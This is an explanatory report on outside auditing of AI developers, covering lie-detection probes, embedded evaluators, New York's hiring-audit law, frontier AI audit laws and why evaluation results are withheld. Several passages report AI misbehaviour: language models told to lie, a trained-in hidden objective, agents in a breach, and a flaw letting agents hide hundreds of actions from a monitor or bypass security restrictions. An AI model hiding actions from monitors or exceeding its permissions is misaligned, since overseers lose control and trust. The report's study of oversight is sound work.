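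In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer receives one query but returns the model's response to another. The researchers made the swap hard to detect by choosing a similar input that gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They scored each probe by the chance that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

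A probe given only the answers scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. The confidence score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, the first hidden layer 0.05, and the middle layer almost nothing. Together these raised the average to only about 0.69, so even full access left many manipulated responses undetected. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model.

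**Lies.** The language models judged whether statements were true, and some were told to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if a model told to deceive gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probes' hidden layer closest to the output improved the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes with no hidden layers scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts. Probes with one hidden layer scored slightly higher, 0.92, with only 100 transcripts, and 0.98 with 3,000.

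The researchers then tested the same probes on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The probes for two of the models did no better than guessing on one kind, in which a model under pressure from a harmful request picks a different answer from the one it would normally give. More access or more data sometimes made the results worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned features specific to the lies they were trained on, perhaps including traces of the instruction to lie.

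### Why the results may not carry over to frontier models

Two of the three tasks used tiny networks with five inputs and three hidden layers, so the researchers could train more than a thousand of them and measure the true fairness gap of each one. Nobody could do this to calibrate an audit of GPT-6 Astra. The lie task used language models that are much closer to real products, but it was only one task, and its lies came from a benchmark. Probes given only the text of the reply scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so a rule about access that suits one model may be wrong for another.

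The paper's charts show the best of 64 runs for each combination of resources, chosen by how well each did on the test data. A real auditor wouldn't know the right answers and couldn't tell which run was best, so they would probably do somewhat worse. But someone may find better methods than these probes. Goyal and colleagues treat their results as a lower limit on what an auditor with given resources can achieve.

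The biggest difference between the experiment and embedded evaluation is the kind of access evaluators get. The experiment varied access to the model's internals, while Apollo and METR are also getting training records, monitoring logs and conversations with staff, which the experiment didn't cover. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which teams tried to find a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, and a team that could only query the model did not. The experiment's finding of diminishing returns from access to hidden layers therefore doesn't imply the same for training data.

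The lie results are a warning for Apollo, which has to judge whether subversive reasoning would be detectable without having thousands of labelled examples of real subversion to learn from. A detector that works on staged deception may fail on real deception, even with access to more layers.

### A few insiders or many outsiders

Goyal and colleagues compare using a few embedded evaluators, who see a lot, with using many outside auditors, who see less but are more independent. Their results suggest that the choice should depend on the question being investigated. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a model treats two groups differently mostly needs to run many queries, which a company can allow without revealing trade secrets. Dozens of universities could do this work, publish all their evidence and check each other's results.

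Two of Apollo's claims concern past events inside a company, namely what training rewarded and what models did during internal use. An outsider could not settle either claim even with unlimited queries to the released model. Embedded evaluators are the only outsiders who can examine the records, and their conclusions are useful even when the public can't see all the evidence.

The weakness of embedding is that readers must trust very few people. If Apollo's method has a flaw, no second team will have the same data to check it against, although METR's work on OpenAI's largest training run may overlap enough to reveal a disagreement. Independent outsiders can catch one another's mistakes more easily, and they can also follow up on embedded work. If Apollo reported that a certain kind of training encourages models to hide errors, others could look for the same effect in open-weight models. The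 signatories of the open letter likewise want embedding to complement, not replace, wider outside access and greater public transparency.

Staffing could still force Apollo and METR to choose between placing six-person teams inside several companies and testing public models at the same rate. Unless they have grown a lot since Brundage and colleagues estimated their staff in January 2026, the six people at OpenAI are about a third of Apollo, and the six at Anthropic are between an eighth and more than a quarter of METR. Accenture could hire many more people, but it is also the evaluator with the strongest commercial reasons to keep a developer happy.

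## Laws that require outside audits

Apollo and METR are working inside OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies agreed to it. A law can instead require a company to accept an outside check. New York City's Local Law 144 has required one since 2023 for software that helps employers decide whom to hire. Biased hiring is a much narrower problem than the risks of frontier AI, but the law has been in force long enough for researchers to study what employers published and a state auditor to study how the city enforced it. In 2026 Illinois became the first state to require audits of frontier developers, but those audits won't start until 2028.

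### What a New York bias audit calculates

Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the company that built the tool does not have to get an audit.

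The auditor first works out the selection rate for each group, which is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. In an example from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), 1,390 men and 1,181 women apply, and the tool selects 667 of the men and 555 of the women:

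- Selection rate for men: 667 / 1,390 = 48.0%
- Selection rate for women: 555 / 1,181 = 47.0%
- Impact ratio for women: 47.0 / 48.0 = 0.98

The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women. When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

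US employers usually judge an impact ratio against 0.8, a rule of thumb from federal discrimination law called the four-fifths rule. A lower ratio suggests that the process may discriminate and deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

Ratios for small groups can be misleading. In the city's example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79 compared with white men, the group with the highest selection rate. Selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The city therefore lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

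The audit also does not measure whether the tool picks good candidates. Software that chose people at random would get ratios close to 1. The audit does not have to cover age or disability either.

### 391 employers and 18 audits

Researchers from Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society searched for these audits a few months after enforcement began in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students searched for material from 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers checked the students' findings and asked the employers to correct any mistakes. Most of the employers hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for others, such as warehouses or restaurants.

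They found audits for 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates for 13 (3%). Only 11 employers had published both. The share with an audit was also 5% among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, so including companies with no current openings there doesn't explain the low figure. The emails to employers revealed two audits that the students had missed, which suggests that an ordinary candidate would struggle to find one.

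It is tempting to conclude that 95% of the employers broke the law, but the study can't show this. Local Law 144 applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the employer decides whether its own tool does. Under the city's rule, a tool meets this test if the employer does any of the following:

- relies only on the tool's output
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
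- uses the output to overrule conclusions reached in another way

If two companies use identical software, but one treats the score as the most important factor and the other weighs it equally with an interview, only the first needs an audit. An outsider can't see how a recruiter weighs a score. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The researchers call the result "null compliance", which means that nobody outside the employer can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. They list seven possible explanations. The employer may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that it is exempt. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have chosen to keep its audit private. It may have sent the notices by post or email, or may have published everything on a page that nobody found.

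The 5% figure is weak evidence about compliance, because the compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used tools covered by the law. Assuming all 18 employers with audits used such tools, the rate was 90% if 20 employers used them, but only 9% if 200 did. Even that assumption is doubtful, since some employers apparently published audits they didn't need. One posted its audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its software was not covered.

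The published audits are probably not typical either. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, which may reflect how the tools really perform, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. The researchers know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but they couldn't find out why.

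An employer can save money by keeping a bad audit result private. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence against the employer. The average of the published ratios therefore probably overstates how fair hiring software in New York is.

### How the city enforced the law

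In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city mostly waited for complaints from the public. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer they were calling about.

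The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Some concerned the quality of the audit or its data, and others concerned the auditor's independence or how the company had posted the results. The department had not used its in-house procedures for such reviews or asked the city's technology office for help, though it could have done both.

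Even a careful check of these companies would have missed the larger problem of employers that used a biased tool and never commissioned an audit. Timko and Schmidt note that the department took the companies' names from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits.

Sources disagree about whether the department can investigate without a complaint. According to *Null Compliance*, the law gives it no power to do so. The Comptroller concluded that the department could look for violations on its own initiative but rarely did. The department blamed a lack of resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. That lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because the department had hardly looked for any.

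It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a way of finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller found. Published audits may therefore improve, but it will be as hard as before to tell why most employers don't publish one.

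*Null Compliance* recommends requiring an audit for any tool that turns an applicant's data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give the score. Employers would also file their audits in a standard format in one public place. The city could then list every audit, but it would still need a way to find employers that had not declared their tools.

### What the frontier AI rules require

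Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) gives developers much less room to decide that it doesn't apply to them. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audit duty covers developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, a figure a company can't easily dispute. From 2028, a missing audit at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic would look like a violation, whereas a missing hiring audit in New York could have many explanations. However, the threshold would exempt a well-funded company that trains a very capable model before it has many customers.

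| Rule | Who it covers | Outside check | Who chooses the auditor | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies that use automated hiring tools | Annual bias audit | The employer | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Annual compliance audit | The developer | January 1, 2028 |
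| New York State RAISE Act, as amended | Large frontier developers | No mandatory audit | Nobody | No audit date |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Evaluation of the model by outsiders, with exceptions | The developer | 2025 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Large frontier developers | Independent audits | Licensed verifiers and other auditors would compete for the work | Bill introduced in July 2026 |

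**Illinois.** Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315 as closely following the definitions and structure of California's SB 53 and New York State's RAISE Act. The most notable addition is a mandatory audit. Illinois also reserves AI regulation to the state, so Chicago couldn't pass its own version of Local Law 144.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that large developers must retain an independent third party to audit their compliance. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which include a model materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The framework must also cover outside evaluations and risks from the company's own use of its models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). An auditor can check whether a developer ran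 the tests promised in its framework, but this is different from testing whether a model is dangerous. If the framework sets a very high threshold for calling a model dangerous, the developer could follow it, pass the audit and still release a model that others would consider unsafe.

SB 315 also has provisions on what auditors can access and on how developers report, keep and publish the results. These matter because a duty to hire an auditor achieves little if the auditor sees only what the developer chooses to show. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the audit duty covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the fines alone may not deter a developer with something serious to hide. Failing a required audit could hurt the developer more than a fine, by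 damaging its reputation with customers and investors.

New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 rely on what developers disclose about themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists the usual duties under such laws, including transparency reports, risk assessments and incident reports, and contrasts them with the independent verification that Illinois has added. Latham & Watkins wrote in July 2026 that the Illinois audit had no equivalent in California or New York law.

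Two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, focus on the auditors. The 2025 draft of SB 813 would have the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers that chose to get certified would gain some legal protection if sued over harm. The 2025 draft of AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Later versions may differ. Like Local Law 144, voluntary certification makes missing evidence hard to interpret, because a developer without a certificate may have failed the review or never applied.

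Signing the voluntary Code of Practice is one way for a developer to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to having qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable in a field with a few hundred specialists, but it lets the developer judge who is qualified.

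The Code's call for "appropriate" access is about as vague as the requirement in AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations cited by Charnock and colleagues, for "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever the evaluator is testing. Neither phrase specifies whether a developer has to show an evaluator the model's activations. An evaluator given only a chat window could call the access inappropriate, and the developer could disagree.

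Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026. It would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no action by early September beyond the bill's referral to two House committees.

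The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says the bill would create a market of licensed "independent verification organizations" and other auditors. The foundation traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete over how best to meet them. Supporters expect verifiers to build track records that others can judge. Whether this rewards strict verifiers depends on who chooses them. An insurer that pays for accidents would want a verifier known for finding problems, while a developer with a launch date might prefer one known to be quick and agreeable.

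### What changed when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how much it matters who picks and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports their two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required factories with high potential to pollute to get regular environmental audits, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers randomly split 473 factories into two groups. One group kept this system, and the other got a new one with four changes:

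- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technical staff went back to a random sample of factories and measured the pollution again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. The factories also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

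The experiment is strong evidence that auditors report more honestly when the audited company has no power over their income. It doesn't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of them together. The repeat measurements may have improved honesty as much as the random assignment did.

In New York City and Illinois, the audited company hires the auditor, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Companies also hire their own outside evaluators under the EU Code. New York City prohibits auditors from working for the employer or the vendor, or holding a financial interest in either, but an auditor can still want to be hired again the next year, as Gujarat's auditors did. The city keeps no list of approved auditors, so an employer unhappy with one auditor can look for another.

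Some of the proposals come a little closer. A licence under the FRONTIER Act would give the government some control over verifiers, but the Act's supporters describe a free market, which doesn't suggest that verifiers would be assigned at random. AB 1405's reporting channel would create a record of misconduct only if someone noticed and reported it. New York's experience with complaints isn't encouraging, and the repeat measurements in Gujarat didn't depend on complaints.

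Brundage and colleagues would go further than these laws. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They would have an oversight body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed US companies.

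It is uncertain how well the Gujarat scheme would work for frontier AI. Pollution is relatively easy to measure twice, because a second team can take its equipment to the same chimney. To check METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, another team would need weeks or months and access to the same confidential records. There are also very few evaluators, each with its own specialty, so a random draw could assign them work outside their expertise, such as sending SecureBio to assess hacking or Irregular to assess biological viruses.

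The central pool seems easier to copy. The developers covered by SB 315 could all pay into a fund, and a public body could use it to pay an auditor suited to each job. Auditors would then no longer fear losing next year's fee, but they would still fear losing access, which METR has described as a pressure on its own work even though it takes no payment from AI companies. To remove that fear, a law would also have to guarantee the appointed auditor access.

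Paying auditors differently would not have solved New York's main problem either, because employers could still have withheld an honest auditor's report from the public. In Gujarat, auditors wrote false reports, whereas the evidence from New York points mostly to employers that kept unfavourable audits private or never commissioned one, although *Null Compliance* could not rule out inaccurate audits as well. A frontier AI law needs to address both problems, for example by paying auditors from a central pool and requiring them to send their reports to the regulator as well as to the developer.

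### What each assurance level would let an auditor conclude

Even an honest auditor who publishes a report can vouch only for what they were able to check. The four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* describe how confident readers can be in the auditor's conclusion, while the Access Levels describe what access a tester receives.

| Assurance level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
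|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Much of the information the company provides | Whether claims about a particular system hold up, if that information is accurate | Yes, at the limit of current practice |
| 2 | Less of what the company says, thanks to more non-public information | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | A near-term goal |
| 3 | Few assumptions | The same across all relevant systems, processes and risks, with more confidence | No |
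| 4 | Not even that the company is honest | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything significant | No |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. The difference matters because a test of one model can miss dangers elsewhere in the company. For instance, an auditor who examined only the released version of GPT-5.6 Sol would have learned nothing about the unreleased model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. At level 2, the auditor would also examine the models staff use internally, the company's security, and how it makes decisions about safety.

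Levels 2 and 4 differ in how reliably an auditor can detect deception by the developer. Suppose a developer runs a test for biological weapons, gets an alarming result and deletes it. A level 2 auditor might notice if a staff member mentioned the test or the records had a gap, but could not guarantee it. A level 4 auditor could rule out such a deletion. This would probably require a way to confirm that the records are complete, which METR and Redwood could do only roughly when they investigated the Hugging Face breach. Brundage and colleagues call for research and early trials to make the two highest levels practical.

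Illinois's first mandatory audits in 2028 will therefore probably reach level 1 or 2, unless the methods improve quickly. A favourable report could show that a developer's records are consistent with what the law requires, but it could not rule out that the developer had tried to mislead its auditor.

An annual audit can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that some conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They want new reviews after major releases and serious incidents, in addition to regular audits. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra. An audit of OpenAI's safeguards completed in June would not have tested them on either later model, and under a yearly schedule the next report would not have been due until the following June.

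## Why results are withheld: the cases compared

An audited company can often keep the result from the public, even where a law requires the audit, as in New York City. The table compares the New York City case with the other six.

| Case and evaluator | Access | Duration | Payment | Control of publication | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 AI agents: SecureBio, Irregular, PacketLabs and others | Often undisclosed | Often undisclosed | Often undisclosed | Mostly the developer | Some outside testing for about 7 agents | Unknown |
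| GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: METR | Unreleased models, chain of thought, OpenAI's answers to questions | Three weeks for GPT-5, undisclosed for Sol | None, but free model use | OpenAI had to approve | METR's results and conclusions | For GPT-5, details of OpenAI's assurances and longer extracts of reasoning |
| Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra: UK AISI | Models with some safeguards off, Astra's chain of thought | "Limited" for Astra | Public funds | AISI wrote its posts, OpenAI wrote the system card | Results on hacking and on unsanctioned attacks | Probably results on biology and chemistry |
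| Hugging Face breach: METR and Redwood | About 1,300 transcripts, a message board, staff interviews | Six days | None, but free model use | OpenAI could redact non-public information | A 91-page report | Most quotations of agents' reasoning, context on the main model |
| AI use inside developers: METR | Internal models in one study, only their scores in the other | One month and eleven weeks | None, but free model use | Companies could redact non-public information | Main conclusions | Most of the best evidence on Anthropic's research pace |
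| Embedded evaluators: METR at Anthropic, Apollo at OpenAI | Close to an employee's for METR, narrower for Apollo | Four months for Apollo | None for METR; OpenAI offers all its assessors payment | Companies can require or request redactions | The terms of access | Too early to tell |
| New York hiring software: auditors hired by employers | Data on applicants | Repeated yearly | From the employer | The employer | Audits from 18 of 391 employers | Some unfavourable audits |

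The depth of evaluators' access seems to affect what is withheld more than payment does, because a company has more to remove from a report when the evaluators have seen more confidential material. METR's longest study, at Anthropic, led to the report with the largest gaps. Whether a company pays its evaluators explains little about who controls publication. METR takes no money from AI companies, yet OpenAI could have blocked some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol.

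Disclosure terms can also differ within one company. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a second project that METR and Redwood carried out at OpenAI, from July 21 to August 11, 2026, which overlapped with their investigation of the Hugging Face breach. In the breach investigation, they could tell readers whether redactions affected their conclusions. In the monitoring review, OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Much of the difference is probably because the breach was already public, while the monitoring system was a defence in active use.

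### When there is no result to publish

The simplest reason for a developer to publish no test results is that nobody tested the product. This may be true of some of the 23 agents for which researchers found no outside tests. The developer then has nothing to protect and could say that no outsider has tested the agent.

Evaluators can also report that they reached no verdict. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the models Apollo has examined and the main findings for each. The entry for Claude Opus 4.6 states that Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment". Readers learn nothing about the model's behaviour from this, but they know not to count Apollo's involvement as a favourable result.

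### Contracts that require approval

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest case of a result that needed the developer's permission. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. One excerpt requires assessors to get written approval before they publish. Confidential information includes the outputs of non-public models, the assessor's own work, and the terms of the agreement.

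A model counts as non-public if people can't use it on the day the assessor wants to publish, and the definition covers individual versions and snapshots. Another excerpt exempts results on the version OpenAI has released. Results from an earlier snapshot, or from a copy without safeguards, would apparently remain confidential after the launch. Evaluators need copies without safeguards to measure the full extent of what a model can do, so the contract may restrict some of the results most relevant to risk.

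The second excerpt also ends most confidentiality obligations after two years, but not those covering trade secrets. Two years is a long time in this field, where OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only 13 months after GPT-5. The excerpts are examples, and individual agreements may differ.

A developer can reasonably check a draft for secrets that the evaluator has included by accident. This kind of review seems to have had little effect on METR's report on GPT-5. METR's Sato listed the redactions in an online comment: details of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone. Evaluators could include a list like this in every report, because it tells readers what kind of material was removed without disclosing the contents.

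The case for keeping the terms themselves secret is weaker. OpenAI has published parts of them, and METR disclosed OpenAI's right of approval at the top of its post on Sol. Neither disclosure revealed how OpenAI builds its models.

### Trade secrets

Anthropic's redactions from METR's November report show how protecting trade secrets can conflict with risk assessment. A person familiar with the negotiations over embedded evaluators told Reuters that this conflict leads to both redactions and disputes.

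Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A company that gave away its latest methods could therefore lose a considerable commercial advantage. But at that rate, many secrets should also lose value quickly, which is an argument for putting an expiry date on redactions.

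Trade secrecy can justify withholding code, training methods and detailed measurements, but it rarely justifies hiding the conclusion or the fact that something is missing. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach shows how an evaluator can mark omissions. OpenAI considered part of one agent's name to be intellectual property, so METR replaced it with "[big]" and explained why. METR also put paraphrased reasoning in curly brackets and noted where OpenAI had removed quantitative details.

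### Information that would help attackers

The case for secrecy was stronger in METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring. The reviewers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor, and a way for OpenAI's Codex agents to potentially bypass security restrictions and act with all of their user's permissions. Publishing instructions for either before OpenAI had fixed the problem could have helped an attacker or a misbehaving agent.

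OpenAI says it has since patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. Once a flaw is fixed, there is less reason to keep it secret, though the details may still help someone attack a similar system. The public summary shows that evaluators can describe what a flaw allows without explaining how to exploit it. The evaluators could also have disclosed that OpenAI had made redactions, since this would hardly help an attacker.

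AISI probably has a similar motive for limiting what it publishes on biology and chemistry. Coarse results in these fields can still be safe to publish. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports on the joint UK and US test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The institutes disclosed that the model scored below human experts on biological research questions, but sometimes above them when it had specialised software. They also said that attempts to get past its safeguards had produced answers to requests it should have refused. Nobody could build a weapon from these findings, but they give readers some idea of the model's abilities.

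### Test questions and the two-sided privacy problem

Evaluators also have reason to keep some information secret. If a developer sees the test questions, the questions may end up in the training data of its next model, deliberately or by accident. A high score would then show only that the model had been trained on the answers. This risk can justify keeping most of the questions private, but not withholding the score, the format of the test or an invented example question.

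Bucknall and colleagues describe a "mutual privacy problem" between developers and evaluators. A privacy problem exists if what the developer wants to keep private (P_M) overlaps with what the evaluator needs to know (R_E), written P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅. The problem is mutual if what the evaluator wants to keep private (P_E) also overlaps with what the developer needs to know (R_M).

An evaluator may need to see the model's internals, which the developer wants to protect from theft. The developer may want to monitor the evaluator to check that it stays within the agreed limits, but would then see the test questions. At present the developer has the advantage, because evaluators usually run their tests through its servers. Some developers promise not to keep the data, and OpenAI offered this to some of its GPT-5 assessors. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify such a promise.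 The creators of the ARC-AGI benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set off the company's servers.

Bucknall and colleagues compare the danger of developers deceiving evaluators to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and other clues to recognise an official test, and reduced emissions only then. A dishonest AI developer might not need such software, since it usually knows when evaluators are testing its model and could give them a different version.

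Researchers have proposed several ways to protect both sides:

| Method | How it would work | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted intermediary | A neutral body sees the whole test and tells each side only what it needs to know | Developers must give up some control, and both sides must trust the intermediary |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer proves mathematically that a result is genuine without revealing the model | The proposals Bucknall and colleagues reviewed let the developer see the whole audit |
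| Secure enclave | A protected part of a chip runs the test so that neither side sees the other's data | An early demonstration could only run benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture |
| Neutral version number | Each version gets an arbitrary label, so an evaluator can tell whether the tested version is the released one | The label needs technical backing, or a dishonest developer could reuse it |

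As of 2025, Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on a cryptographic guarantee that a developer was not recording an evaluator's questions. Such a guarantee would be one of the most useful protections for evaluators.

Withholding test methods from the developer can also make testing less effective. Anthropic said that it could have helped ARC (now METR) find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about ARC's methods. Bucknall and colleagues respond that a developer could provide much of this help without seeing the test, by giving the evaluator more information.

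These methods work best for tests with fixed questions and automatic scoring. They would have helped little with METR's study of Anthropic's research pace, which relied on interviews and company records. METR had already seen most of the evidence, and Anthropic objected to its publication.

### The need to be invited back

METR and Redwood admitted that wanting developers to keep inviting investigators had affected their report on the Hugging Face breach. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, former METR researcher Lawrence Chan says that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." He attributes short testing periods and limited access to the same problem.

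Personal ties can add to the pressure. NPR reports that METR has disclosed sharing a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field. METR says it has since adopted a conflict of interest policy.

Fear of losing access does not justify withholding anything. It could lead an evaluator to leave out a finding that the company would have allowed. Readers can't detect the omission from a redaction statement, because the company did not redact anything. Evaluators can at least disclose the pressure, as METR did, and publish the terms that create it.

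A company can also limit a report in advance by restricting what evaluators see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave its four embedded assessors different terms. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. (The parent organisation of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI.)

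Conversations with staff are restricted too. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, adds that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. This could matter a great deal because staff often mention problems to each other before anyone writes a formal report.

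OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships. In the meantime, a list of refused requests to speak to staff would help readers judge how much these limits affected the work.

### Political pressure and the lack of a duty to publish

The unpublished NIST study from 2024 is the only one of these cases in which people involved blamed politics. A government can have good reasons to keep details of an attack secret, but avoiding conflict with a new administration is not one of them. NIST could have published a general description of the flaws and the study's criticism of NIST's own guidance, and shared the details with the affected companies.

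Political decisions may also determine which agency publishes results. *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that US officials were fighting over who should control AI model testing. One proposal would create a large testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence, shifting authority away from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. An intelligence agency would probably publish less, but the dispute is not evidence that anyone has suppressed a result.

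In most of the seven cases, no law required the developer to publish the outside findings, so it didn't have to give a reason for withholding them. New York City requires employers to publish audits of hiring software, but it lets them decide whether their software is covered, so the requirement has had little visible effect.

Incidents raise the same problem. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California is suing OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". This is an allegation, and the number does not show how serious the other incidents were. To let outsiders check such a claim, developers could publish the date of each incident, the model involved and the harm done without revealing trade secrets or methods of attack.

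### Why uninvited researchers hold back

Researchers who test public products independently don't need a developer's approval to publish, but they may still decide not to. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) describes three deterrents.

Leading companies' terms of service prohibited users from getting around safeguards, which is what a safeguard test involves. Researchers can also lose their accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works. Replacing the accounts can cost hundreds of dollars, and companies may block the researcher's email address or credit card.

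Researchers also risk being sued. In the United States, a company could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act on bypassing technical protections. It is uncertain how these laws apply to attacks on AI models, but OpenAI has argued in its dispute with the New York Times that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

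These risks can affect what researchers study as well as what they publish. Longpre and colleagues report that some choose milder problems, or share findings only with a few close colleagues. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among people who already do this work, so it may miss the strongest effect, which is to deter researchers from starting at all.

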